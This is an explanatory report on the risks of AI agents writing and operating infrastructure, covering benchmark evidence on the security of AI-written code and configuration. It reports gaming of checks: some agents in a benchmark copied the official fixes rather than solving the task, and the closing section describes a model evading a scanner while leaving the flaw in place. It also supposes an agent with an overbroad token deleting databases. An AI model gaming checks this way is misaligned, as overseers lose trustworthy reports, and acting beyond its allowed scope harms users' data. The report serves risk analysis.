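# Risks when AI agents operate infrastructure that AI itself generated

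## What does it mean for AI to run systems that AI built, and how common is it?

Software companies now use AI agents to write software and to keep it running once customers depend on it, jobs they used to give to people. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work towards a goal over many steps. It reads files, runs commands and calls other services, choosing each step based on the result of the last. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI agent that reads, writes and tests code in a project. The same kind of agent can also restart servers, change their settings or delete them if it has the passwords. When agents do both jobs in one system, the agent that changes the live system may be working on parts that no person has written or read.

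### From idea to live service

Take a small web application. A physiotherapy clinic wants its patients to book appointments online and to get a reminder by email.

A programmer writing an application used to make dozens of small decisions, such as what happens when two patients pick the same appointment slot at the same moment, or which ready-made library to trust. A coding agent can now make all of them from a one-paragraph description. Vibe coding means describing the software this way and accepting the result largely unread. Doron Grinstein, who runs the infrastructure company Control Plane, writes that vibe coding tools have millions of users, and that a meaningful share of them have never written a line of code by hand. His essay was written for CNCF, the foundation behind much of the open-source software that runs cloud servers. Users without coding experience may not know that the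 agent had to decide how to handle double bookings.

The app stores appointments in a database, so its builder must decide how to lay out the data and who may read which rows. A patient who logs in should see only her own bookings. If that rule is missing, the app still works in a demonstration, because the person trying it looks only at his own bookings. The missing rule is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the system should forbid.

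Engineers used to set up the servers that run code and databases by hand, in a hosting company's control panel. Many teams now use infrastructure as code, which means they declare servers, networks, databases and access rules in text files. A tool compares the files with what exists, then creates, changes or deletes resources to make the two match, so removing a few lines from a file can delete a database. An agent can write these files too, choosing the host, the number of servers and the backup schedule. Grinstein says that agents keep picking the same few simple services because those require the least context to operate, and that the typical result has one region, one credential that can do everything and a database layout that nobody reviewed. He sells the more elaborate alternative and gives no counts, so this is an informed impression from someone with a commercial interest. Simple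 managed services also leave fewer decisions to the agent, which may suit a clinic with no engineer.

The access rules come next. A permission specifies which person, program or agent may do what to which resource, and a token is a secret string that proves to a service that the caller holds certain permissions. The booking app needs to read and write a few tables and to send email. Under the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the permissions its task needs, the app's token would allow only those actions. Working out this short list is tedious because any missing permission causes an error later, whereas a token that allows everything works the first time. An engineer used to choose between the two, but now an agent may. The choice determines the blast radius, which is how much of a system a single mistaken action can damage. If the token allows everything,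 one wrong command can reach everything the clinic keeps online.

Careful teams test a change in staging, a copy of the system, before they deploy it to production, the live system that users depend on. A second engineer reads the change, and somebody declares it ready. An agent can now propose the change, run the tests, merge it into the shared code and deploy it, which leaves the agent to decide what "ready" means. Grinstein writes that for the engineers who keep services up, production is a set of testable claims about things like how long the slowest one in a hundred requests take at peak load, whether anyone has rehearsed the switch to the backup, and how fast the team can reverse a bad deployment. To an agent, he writes, "production is a URL that returns 200", where 200 is the code a web server sends to report success.

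After launch, monitoring software tracks measurements such as the error rate and raises an alarm when one crosses a preset threshold. An on-call engineer would read the logs, form a theory of the cause and choose a remedy, such as restarting a server, going back to the previous day's version or clearing a full disk. An agent can now do all of that within minutes, even when nobody is awake. Most of those remedies are easy to reverse, but deleting data is hard to reverse unless a backup exists or the host offers soft delete, which lets someone undo a deletion for a set period.

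### Who writes and who operates

In an AI-built, AI-run system, AI produced most of the code, configuration or permissions, and agents also change the system while it is live. This arrangement is easy to confuse with two others, and evidence about one of the three does not apply to the rest.

Often AI writes the code and people operate the system. The generated code may well contain faults, but an engineer makes each change to the live system and can stop when something looks odd. In other cases, people wrote the system and AI operates it, as when a bank lets an agent respond to alarms from a fifteen-year-old payments program. The risk then depends on how well the agent diagnoses problems and what its access token lets it do, and hardly at all on the quality of AI-written code. Someone may also still remember why an unusual setting is there.

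In the clinic's case, AI both built the system and runs it. The agent that receives the alarm works on code from an earlier agent session and uses a token whose scope an agent also chose. It generally starts from the files and any notes the earlier session left. The clinic's manager cannot judge whether the agent's account of the problem is right.

If an agent deletes a database in a hand-built system, that is evidence about agents as operators, not about generated code. A data leak from a vibe-coded app that no agent has operated since launch is evidence only about the code. The distinction can be less clear when a system is partly AI-written. For example, an old, hand-written program may have recently gained AI-written access rules, and an agent that now operates it relies on AI's work for permissions.

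### The worry as a chain of claims

The case for thinking AI-built, AI-run systems especially fragile has five links, and each could turn out false.

1. *Generated parts carry faults.* So do parts that people write. The claim therefore needs more faults per line, or a great many more lines. Volume would be enough on its own: if the fault rate stays put while a team ships eight times as much code, eight times as many faults arrive for the same number of people to catch.
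2. *Later agents build on those faults.* Coding agents read the existing code before they add to it. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested whether agents copy insecure patterns from existing code into new code, a tendency they call vulnerability propagation, and found it in every agent they tried. Their experiments cover one step of work. That each copied flaw becomes the template for the next, so that a project decays over months, is their inference.
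3. *AI reviewers miss them.* Suppose a reviewer overlooks one fault in ten. If its blind spots have nothing to do with the writer's, nine in ten of the writer's faults get caught. If writer and reviewer are the same model, or models with similar training, the faults that the writer fails to notice may be exactly the ones the reviewer fails to notice too, and the second look adds little.
4. *No person holds a full picture.* Cognitive debt is the gap between what a team understands of its system and what it needs to understand to work on it. Nobody at a large bank understood the whole of its software before AI either, so the claim has to be a narrower one: that people lose the ability to work out the relevant part when they need it.
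5. *An operating agent acts quickly on a wrong picture.* It misreads the cause of an alarm, holds a token with a wide blast radius, and finishes before anyone looks.

The last link can do harm without the other four. An agent with a broad access token and a mistaken understanding of the system can wreck even software that people wrote carefully. The first four can also all be present without causing a sudden disaster, if agents may only propose changes and a person who understands the changes applies them. The result is then the usual gradual problems of bad software. The combination is worse than its parts only if agents misunderstand AI-built systems more often than human-built ones, or if anyone is less likely to notice the mistake in time.

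### How much of the code AI writes

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code. The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by fall 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Sun and colleagues cite the 75% as "agent-generated" code, but Pichai described it as "AI-generated" and approved by engineers, as reported by Kanchwala (2026) in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*. "AI-generated" is a broader category that could include the completions an editor offers while a person types. Google's figure describes code that AI writes under human review, and it does not show who operates that code.

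Anthropic's share is higher still. Its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its stock-market listing (reported in Montoro, 2026, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of merged code above 80% in May, up from low single digits before Claude Code's first release in February 2025. Engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work.

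The prospectus also reports that average daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports a multiple of eight for the second quarter and includes Anthropic's caution that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. The two multiples may not measure the same thing, because the eight describes a typical engineer, while the 45 is an average that a few people directing many agents could raise substantially. Montoro notes that Anthropic does not define a "contribution" in the prospectus or make clear how much generated code reaches production without human edits. The amount of unedited code in production would be a better indicator of fragility than either multiple.

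Both companies build the models they use, so neither is typical. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, including coding agents, surveyed over 15,000 professional developers worldwide between May and July 2026. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of them used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Its *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports that, on average, developers estimated that agents alone wrote about 47% of their work code from the previous month, that they wrote 38% themselves with some AI help, and that they wrote 27% unaided. The shares add up to 112% because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints, so the 47% figure is only precise enough to mean "a bit under half".

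Agent use varies widely. About 22% of developers have agents write more than 80% of their code. In China, Japan and South Korea, roughly a third do, compared with about 16% in Europe and the UK. The breakdown by programming language suggests that agent use may be high in infrastructure work. Developers who work mainly in Go, the language of Kubernetes and much other cloud software, are among the heaviest users, with 54–55% of their code coming from agents, while those who work in C and C++ still write 38% by hand. But JetBrains asked about code in general, and nine in ten respondents were programmers rather than operations staff, so the survey gives no separate share for configuration or permissions. A few firms are at the far end of the range, including StrongDM, whose "software factory" bars people from writing or reviewing the code.

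### How much of the running AI does

The data here are more limited. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents used AI agents at work. SecurityBrief UK's *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (2026) gives the sample as 1,100 developers and technology professionals in 177 countries, and reports that overall use rose from 31% a year earlier and daily use from 14% to 37%. The gap between 59% and JetBrains' 90% shows how much these figures depend on who is surveyed and what counts as an agent. Both surveys cover any use at work, most of which is presumably writing code.

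People report limiting how much autonomy they give agents. Stack Overflow found that 60% of respondents block agents from making unapproved system changes and that 68% prefer predictable single-agent setups to complicated multi-agent ones. Pan and colleagues studied many kinds of agents that companies had deployed. According to The Decoder's *Corporate AI agents use simple workflows with human oversight*, they found that 68% of the agents take fewer than ten steps before a person has to intervene, and 47% take fewer than five. A low step count limits how far an agent can stray from its task, but not how much damage a single step, such as deleting a database, can do.

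Public projects appear less restrained. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* covers 268 agent-made changes merged on the code-hosting site GitHub between mid-July and mid-August 2026, counting only projects that belong to an organisation or have some following. GitHub shows no human reviewer for 54.5% of them, with a margin of error of about six points either way. The share that nobody read is probably lower, because a lone maintainer who reads her agent's change before merging it leaves no review on record. Merging a change also doesn't put it into a live system unless the team deploys automatically after every merge.

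None of these figures reliably measures the share of agents holding tokens that let them change production, which would settle how common AI-built, AI-run systems are. The 60% from Stack Overflow comes closest. The other 40% do not necessarily let agents change production, since some may have agents that never touch a live system, and "system changes" could also mean changes to a developer's own machine. The 60% doesn't measure safety either, because a person who insists on approving every change may approve whatever the agent asks for. Survey answers may also miss access that nobody meant to grant, because a coding agent on a developer's laptop can often use whatever tokens the developer has stored there, including the ones for production.

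## How good and how secure is the code that AI writes?

The argument that systems built and run by AI are fragile starts from the claim that AI-generated code has faults. Coding agents now usually write code that does what the user asked for, but they are far less reliable at writing code that keeps out attackers. Studies disagree about how unreliable they are at this, partly because researchers test security in different ways.

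### Why code can work and still be unsafe

An online shop can have the same kind of flaw as the clinic's booking app has when its access rule is missing. A customer finds her invoice at a web address ending in 1041, changes the number to 1042 and sees a stranger's invoice, because the page doesn't check whether the invoice belongs to her.

Most teams judge code with functional tests, which run the program and compare what it does with what it should do. A test for the invoice page would log in as a customer, open her invoice and check the total. The page would pass, and the flaw would be caught only if somebody thought to test whether a customer could request an invoice that isn't hers. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026), written for the security company Endor Labs, gives a less obvious example from the programming language Vyper. In the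 safe version, a program copies the contents of an array before it records the array's length. If those two steps are swapped, every functional test in the project still passes, but the program can write outside the memory set aside for the array.

Scanners read code without running it and look for patterns that often go wrong, such as a database query assembled from whatever the user typed. They cost little to run on a lot of code, but they raise false alarms and miss real flaws, and their accuracy varies with the programming language and framework (von Arx, Mündler et al., 2025, *AutoBaxBuilder*). The invoice flaw is hard for a scanner to catch because it is a missing line, which leaves no dangerous code to detect. Whether the page needs that line depends on who is supposed to see what.

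The most convincing evidence of a security flaw in generated code is an exploit, which is a working attack. For example, a researcher might run a generated application, log in as one customer and request another customer's invoice. If the application returns the invoice, the flaw is real, but a failed request shows only that this attack didn't work.

A benchmark's measure of security depends heavily on which attacks it uses. *BaxBench* (2025) has models write the server side of web applications, then attacks the result with exploits written by security experts. When von Arx and colleagues had a model write new exploits for the same applications, these marked more than twice as many applications insecure as the experts' exploits had. The new exploits also missed 164 insecure programs that the experts' had caught, mostly because they did not check for passwords stored in plain text. A benchmark's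 "secure" rate is therefore best read as an upper limit. Exploits can also penalise code unfairly. The team left out attacks that try to exhaust a server's resources, because these often marked programs down for behaviour that the specification had never mentioned.

### What the benchmarks find

Early research tested tools that suggested code while a programmer typed. In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub's Copilot in security-relevant situations and found vulnerabilities in roughly 40% of the code it produced. Neil Perry and colleagues later found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Kraishan notes in *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) that a user study by Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues partly conflicted with Perry's findings.

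Researchers have since tested whole programs. *BaxBench* combines 28 application descriptions with 14 web frameworks to make 392 tasks. Von Arx and colleagues added 40 new descriptions, called AutoBaxBench. The best model they tried was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. On the original tasks, 81% of its programs worked and 60% both worked and withstood every exploit. On the new tasks, 83% worked, but only 36% were also secure. The team had designed the new tasks so that a careless programmer would leave attackers an obvious way in, and their exploits were stricter. The size of the applications doesn't explain the drop, since the model did no better than 36% on the simplest new ones, which have a single function each.

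A small BaxBench experiment from October 2026 had similar results. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes one run without any security reminder, in which 26 of 28 applications worked and 17 of those were also secure. In another run, an agent received written security requirements, and 16 of its 19 working applications were secure. The two runs used different frameworks and only one used an agent, so the difference in their results doesn't measure the effect of the requirements.

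Most professional programming adds to an existing project. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from this kind of work. The team searched open-source Python projects for changes that fixed a vulnerability. For each one, they went back to the version before the fix, removed the feature that contained the flaw, and had an agent write it again from a description of what it should do. The project's functional tests show whether the new feature works. The tests that came with the original fix, which the team checked and sometimes revised, show whether it is safe. The benchmark has 186 tasks, in projects that average 236,000 lines of code.

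Claude Sonnet 4, running in the agent program SWE-agent, wrote a working feature in 57% of the tasks and a feature that was both working and secure in 11.8%. About four in five of its working features were insecure. One was a password check for Django, a widely used web framework. The secure version takes about the same time to respond whether or not an account has a usable password. The agent's version returned immediately when the password was unusable, so an attacker can time the responses to learn which usernames exist.

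SusVibes contains only features that a human programmer first wrote insecurely, so these percentages don't describe ordinary code, and the original programmers would score zero on security. The benchmark shows that agents often write insecure code where people have done so before, but it can't show whether agents do so more often than people.

The agents already had a general reminder to consider security, and more specific warnings helped only a little. When Zhao and colleagues also told the agents which type of weakness to avoid, the share of features that were both working and secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, while the share that worked at all fell from 57% to 55.4%. When the agents listed the likely weaknesses themselves, 14.5% of features were working and secure, and 50% worked at all. Focusing on security apparently made the agents somewhat worse at building working features.

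Security reminders helped more in tests by Sun and colleagues, where agents wrote small applications from scratch. A one-line instruction to follow security best practices substantially raised the share of secure programs for Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM 5.3. These models are newer than those in the SusVibes experiment and the tasks are easier, and either difference could explain the larger effect.

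### Do newer models write safer code?

Two security vendors regularly publish results on AI-written code, and in 2026 they came to opposite conclusions. Both sell products that seem more necessary when that code is worse.

Veracode finds no meaningful progress in the security of AI-written code. Its July press release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), puts the average security pass rate at 56% across more than 100 models and four rounds of testing. The latest round covered 11 new models and 80 tasks. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores highest at 68%, and six of the 11 models score between 50% and 53%. According to Veracode's summary, large models did no better than small ones, and coding models did no better than general ones. Results varied much more by type of flaw. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) reports that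 models wrote safe code only 15% of the time in tasks that tested for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run the attacker's code in another visitor's browser.

Endor Labs runs an extended version of SusVibes on commercial agents. *Is AI coding safe?*, which Endor Labs published when it launched the project, also concluded that agents were not getting better at writing safe code, but the company's later results contradict that. The first two rows of the table come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and the rest come from figures that Haynes published in September 2026. The last column is the difference between the previous two.

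| Model and agent program | Working | Working and secure | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent (run in February 2026) | 55.3% | 7.8% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.5, Cursor (run in April 2026) | 84.9% | 24.0% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% |

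With Claude Sonnet 4, about one working feature in seven was secure, compared with more than two in five for the last three models in the table. Haynes attributes the increase to Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but the earlier Opus 5 had already reached 44%, slightly more than either.

These scores are not very precise. Endor Labs first gave the March run of GPT-5.4 a security score of 17.3% and later changed it to 21.8%, so differences of four or five points between models may mean little. Models can also score well by copying the fixes, which are public. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reported that some agents had found the official fix in their working folder or had reproduced it from their training data. Endor Labs now looks for such cases and removes them from the scores. It confirmed 38 for Opus 5, 17 for Fable 5.1 and only one for GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna,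 2026) reports no confirmed cases for GPT-6 Astra. The clearest evidence of improvement is therefore the rise from 20.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 34.1% for GPT-6 Astra, in the same agent program. That rise is also too large to be explained by rescoring of the size seen so far.

Veracode's flat average is compatible with large gains by a few leading models, because an average over more than 100 models, many of them small or old, will hardly move when a few improve. The large gains also came with models released after GPT-5.5, which led both Veracode's latest round and Endor Labs' spring ranking.

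Newer models don't always write safer code. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, had four Claude models repeatedly write Python programs from 26 descriptions and checked the programs with two scanners. Sonnet 5 wrote a first draft without any warnings 35% of the time, compared with 47% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.8 did best, at 54%. Scanner warnings are weaker evidence than successful exploits, and 26 descriptions is a small sample, but a team that upgrades its model shouldn't assume that security will improve. When Surikov had the models repair their code, between 15% and 22% of the repairs introduced a new type of warning.

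The best models of late 2026 write safer code than the best models of 2025, but a team that accepts whatever passes its functional tests would still merge about as many vulnerabilities as before. As the last column of the table shows, Claude Sonnet 4 produced a working but insecure feature in 47.5% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 48%. The newer model secures a larger share of its working features, but it also gets many more features to work, including ones that an older model would have visibly failed at.

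### How agents' code compares with people's

Most studies of AI-written code don't compare it with human-written code, so their fault rates are hard to interpret. Surikov cites a scan by Schreiber and Tippe that found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 public files attributed to AI tools. The rate for human-written files could be higher or lower.

Kraishan's study from September 2026 is the most useful comparison so far. It covers 37,623 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept (merge) or decline. Five commercial agents opened 33,596 of them, and people opened the other 4,027. All were opened between late December 2024 and July 2025 in public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. Kraishan took the human changes from 810 projects that also had changes by agents, and limited how many could come from each project.

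To compare security, Kraishan searched the lines added in 8,933 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript pull requests for eight kinds of suspicious pattern, such as a password written directly into the code. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' changes and 4.6% of the human ones. Agents were less likely to write passwords and keys into the code (0.9% against 2.2%) or to use commands that run text as code (0.2% against 0.8%). Claude Code was the exception, with a suspicious pattern in 9.5% of its changes. Its typical change was also more than nine times as long as a human one, which gives a pattern more chances to appear. Per line, the differences between any agent and people were negligible.

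Kraishan then followed the merged changes for 90 days and counted reverts, in which a maintainer undoes a change. The merged shares in this table are calculated from the study's totals.

| Who wrote the change | Pull requests | Typical size (lines) | Merged | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4,027 | 52 | 76% | 11.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 63 | 83% | 6.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 76 | 43% | 12.5% |
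| Devin | 4,827 | 61 | 54% | 14.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 96 | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 495 | 59% | 10.5% |

Maintainers reverted Codex's changes about half as often as people's, and Devin's somewhat more often than people's. Chance could explain the differences between the other three agents and people. The agents differ from each other more than agents as a group differ from people, so Kraishan argues against treating AI-written code as one category.

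Agents' code didn't need noticeably more upkeep either. Kraishan counted later changes to the file that each pull request had altered most. Copilot's files had fewer later changes than people's files. Cursor and Claude Code were slightly below the human level, and Codex was slightly above it. Claude Code looks far better when Kraishan divides by the size of the pull request, with a median of 0.5 later changes per 100 lines against 5.3 for people. But dividing by size makes anyone who submits very large changes look better, so the raw counts are a fairer guide.

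Kraishan concludes that the feared maintenance burden had not appeared on these measures, at least within 90 days and in popular projects. This is good evidence against the idea that agents' code is generally worse than people's, but weaker evidence about code that nobody reads, because the follow-up covers only changes that maintainers had accepted. They had merged less than half of Copilot's. People also decide which jobs to give an agent, and they may pick the simple, well-defined ones.

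The revert figures cover all of the agents' merged changes that Kraishan could trace, not only those in the 810 projects shared with people, so differences between projects may explain some of the gap. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages attached to later changes in the same file. This method misses cases where a maintainer rewrites bad code without mentioning it, and it may sometimes count the reversal of a different change.

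The security comparison also leaves out the invoice flaw. Its eight patterns search for suspicious text, so they can't detect a missing check on who may see what. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), an audit of products already online, such access control failures were among the most common serious vulnerabilities. Agents could be better than people at keeping passwords out of code and still be worse at deciding who gets access. The agents in the comparison are from 2025, and current ones may do better.

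### Whole applications and large rewrites

Benchmarks of small tasks can hide large differences in ability. In *Vibe Code Bench*, Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026) had 16 models build complete web applications from plain descriptions, with up to five hours for each application. Another agent then clicked through each application as a user would, for example to create an account or make a payment. The agent could complete 61.8% of these user tasks in applications built by the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, and 57.6% in those built by Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 is only 2.8 points ahead of the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 on SWE-bench, a popular test of fixing bugs in existing projects, but the gap was 42.7 points when both had to build whole applications. Models that tried out their own work in a browser while building tended to score higher. These results are for models from early 2026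 and cover only whether the applications worked.

Agents also struggle when they have to keep extending their own code. Snorkel AI, a company that makes training data and tests for AI, runs a benchmark with 196 checkpoints across 36 problems. At its best setting, GPT-6 Astra passed 69% of the checkpoints under the most lenient scoring rule and 16% under the strictest.

Yet agents have completed much larger jobs when an existing program defined the right result. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig. GitHub used agents to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent in more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Engineer's Codex, in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), reports that this took about three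 and a half months and roughly $120,000 in AI costs. The engineer who did most of the work, with a team's support, thought a full team would previously have needed a year or two.

A rewrite is close to an ideal job for an agent. Engineers can run the old program's tests on the new one, or give both versions the same input and compare the results, so the agent gets a clear signal whenever it breaks something. Rust also helps because its compiler rejects many programs that would misuse memory. The number of defects that users run into after the switch would be a better measure of quality than speed or cost.

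The clinic's booking app from the earlier example has no old version to compare with. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, both depend on its reading of a one-paragraph request, and any rule it didn't think of will be missing from both. Rewriting an existing program only partly avoids this problem. If the old program showed customers each other's invoices and no test checked for that, a faithful copy will do the same and pass every test.

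## Are the configuration and permissions that AI writes safe?

A configuration fault takes effect as soon as the infrastructure tool applies the file. If the file makes a storage area public, anyone who finds the address can read the contents. Another example is the lack of row-level access rules in some apps built with Lovable, a vibe coding service. Many flaws in application code, by contrast, do nothing until somebody sends the request that triggers them. The online shop from the previous section reveals a stranger's invoice only when a customer changes the number in the address. Functional tests rarely catch configuration faults, just as they miss the invoice flaw.

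Studies so far suggest that AI-written configuration draws more security warnings than human-written configuration. The size of the gap is uncertain, and most of the evidence comes from models that are no longer the best. Researchers know much less about the permissions that AI writes.

### What one permission can put at risk

Suppose the clinic hosts its booking app on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and keeps patients' intake forms in a bucket, which is a container for files. AWS denies every request until a policy allows it, and in a policy an asterisk stands for anything, as *CloudFix* (2025) explains. Here are the central lines of two policies, slightly simplified:

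```
Allow   Action: *              Resource: *
Allow   Action: s3:GetObject   Resource: arn:aws:s3:::clinic-forms/*
```

The first line allows every action on every resource in the clinic's account. The second allows only reading files in the clinic-forms bucket.

Suppose an agent tries to delete old test data but picks the wrong target. Under the first policy, it could delete the appointments database, empty the bucket and remove any backups that aren't locked against deletion. If the database has a setting that blocks accidental deletion, the agent could switch it off, because the policy allows that too. It could also create a new administrator account. The second policy would block all of these actions because it only allows reading, but the agent could still leak patients' forms if it had a way to send them out.

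Allowing `s3:*` grants all 106 actions in AWS's storage service, including deletion, according to *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026).

### How AI's configuration compares with people's

In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) ran three security scanners, Checkov, Trivy and KICS, on AI-written and human-written configuration. Each scanner checked every file against its own list of security rules. To get the AI-written files, Shaw gave models 100 descriptions of something to deploy, 60 of them simple and 40 with many parts. Shaw used nine models from six companies and also ran two of the models in modes meant to make them reason for longer, which made 12 setups in total. These produced 1,196 files. The human-written files were 634 templates from three public collections.

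Each broken rule counts as a finding. A file that declares more resources has more chances to break a rule, so Shaw divided the number of findings by the number of resources.

Even this rate depends on how many resources a file contains. Human files with a single resource had 4.51 findings per resource, while those with 20 or more had 1.10. One likely reason is that people often declare a protection, such as a block on public access to a bucket, as a separate resource, which both removes a finding and raises the resource count. The human files averaged about five resources, while the AI's files for complex tasks averaged about 50. If Shaw had ignored size, the median complex file from Claude Opus 4.6 would have looked safer than the median human file, with 0.68 findings per resource against 1.00. Shaw therefore compared AI-written files with human files of similar size.

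On this measure, all 12 configurations produced 3.21 to 3.87 times as many findings per resource as people did. The gap was widest in the smallest files.

| Resources in the file | AI's findings per resource, as a multiple of people's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 to 5 | 2.3 |
| 6 to 10 | 1.8 |
| 11 to 20 | 2.3 |
| 20 or more | 1.4 (not statistically significant) |

Shaw points out that reviewers are least likely to study a five-line bucket definition closely, although such small files have the largest relative gap.

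The figure for one-resource files may be too high, however. The multiple is below 2.5 in every other group, so the overall multiple of more than three depends heavily on the smallest files. Shaw's software undercounted resources in two of the four file formats, CloudFormation and Kubernetes, which account for 240 of the AI's files. It counted an average of about one resource per file in these formats. Shaw warns against comparing formats for this reason, but the undercount could also have put larger files into the one-resource group and attributed all their findings to a single resource.

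Files for Terraform, the most widely used infrastructure-as-code tool, are a useful check because Shaw considers the count most reliable for them. AI-written Terraform files averaged 4.60 findings per resource, compared with 2.75 for human-written ones. The AI-written files were also about ten times as large, which should have lowered their rate, so some gap seems to be real.

Shaw acknowledges a more serious limitation. Of the 100 prompts, 52 asked for an insecure state, such as a server with a public address and an open port for remote login, so a security finding in the resulting file shows that the model followed instructions. Shaw originally described the prompts as purely functional and corrected this after another researcher, Lokesh Chauhan, audited the published data. When Shaw left out the insecure requests, every configuration still had at least 2.4 times the human rate.

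It is harder to tell what a model chooses when nobody mentions security. Shaw classified only 15 prompts as describing a function and nothing else, and Chauhan only 10. On those prompts, the AI's rate was 4.0 times the human rate by Shaw's classification and 2.5 times by Chauhan's. Shaw concludes that the benchmark can't measure the models' default behaviour.

The human templates were also written for other tasks, and many are teaching examples, which may be simpler or tidier than what companies run. A finding also doesn't prove that an attacker could get in. The two scanners that rate severity rated 18% of their findings in the AI's files as high or critical. Shaw doesn't give severity ratings for the human files, so the extra findings could be mostly minor.

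Only 27% to 35% of the files from the leading models passed a check for valid structure. A person or another agent would have to correct the rest before deploying them. The models wrote each file in response to a single request and could not run a scanner or read error messages, so a coding agent that tests its own work might do better. The benchmark also leaves out Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which did best in Endor Labs' tests of application code.

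Even with these caveats, the result contrasts with Kraishan's finding of negligible differences per line between agents' and people's application code. An agent that writes good application code may not write equally good configuration.

### Does it help to ask for secure configuration?

Some models write much more secure configuration when asked to. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested seven models on 17 AWS tasks with three levels of security instruction. The lowest level didn't mention security, the middle one gave general guidelines, and the highest listed the rules of two scanners, Checkov and Trivy, and the settings needed to satisfy them. A file passed Checkov only if it broke none of the rules, and passed Trivy if it had no finding of medium severity or worse.

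| Model (files compared) | Scanner | No mention | General guidelines | Exact rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (134) | Trivy | 4 | 102 | 124 |
| Claude Opus 4 (134) | Checkov | 0 | 4 | 31 |
| GPT-5.4 (141) | Trivy | 2 | 51 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 (141) | Checkov | 0 | 0 | 2 |

GPT-5.4 did worse with the exact rules than with general guidelines, apparently because the detailed prompts led it to write more elaborate setups, which scored lower on Trivy. The four smaller open models hardly improved at any level. One of them, WizardCoder-33B, wrote valid Terraform 78% of the time, but none of it passed Checkov.

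The near-zero scores without security instructions are less alarming than they look, because requiring a file to have no findings is a demanding standard. At least half of Shaw's human templates had one or more findings per resource, so they would have failed it too. The two scanners' results for Claude Opus 4's files also differ so much that "secure" means little unless one knows which rules a scanner applies. But the clinic's manager can't list Checkov's rules in her prompt, so unless the agent's maker has added security instructions, she is likely to get results close to those in the first column.

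Users may also ask for something unsafe without realising it. Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026), in *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, wrote 89 requests based on insecure patterns in real configuration scripts, such as protecting passwords with the outdated SHA-1 method, and gave them to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Only 7% of the resulting scripts were secure. 75% of GPT-4o's scripts and 56% of Gemini's had a weakness and no warning about it. Explicitly asking for secure code raised the share of secure scripts to 17% for GPT-4o and 8% for Gemini.

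Both models are old, and the requests were designed to mislead them. The lack of warnings matters more than the low scores. An experienced engineer who asks for an open port may have a reason and want the model to comply, but a clinic manager who asks for a database she can reach from home may not know she is asking to expose it to the whole internet.

Training can make models better at recognising configuration weaknesses. In *GENSIAC*, Li, Grella and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the open model CodeLlama on examples of nine common types. Its F1 score rose from 0.303 to 0.858. This score has a maximum of 1 and penalises both missed weaknesses and false alarms.

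### Repairs that satisfy only the scanner

Teams can run a scanner on AI-written configuration and have a model repair whatever it flags, but the model may remove the warning without fixing the problem. For example, if the scanner flags a policy that uses an asterisk to cover every resource, the model could split the policy into two statements and move the asterisk somewhere the scanner doesn't check. The warning would disappear, but the policy would still grant the same permissions.

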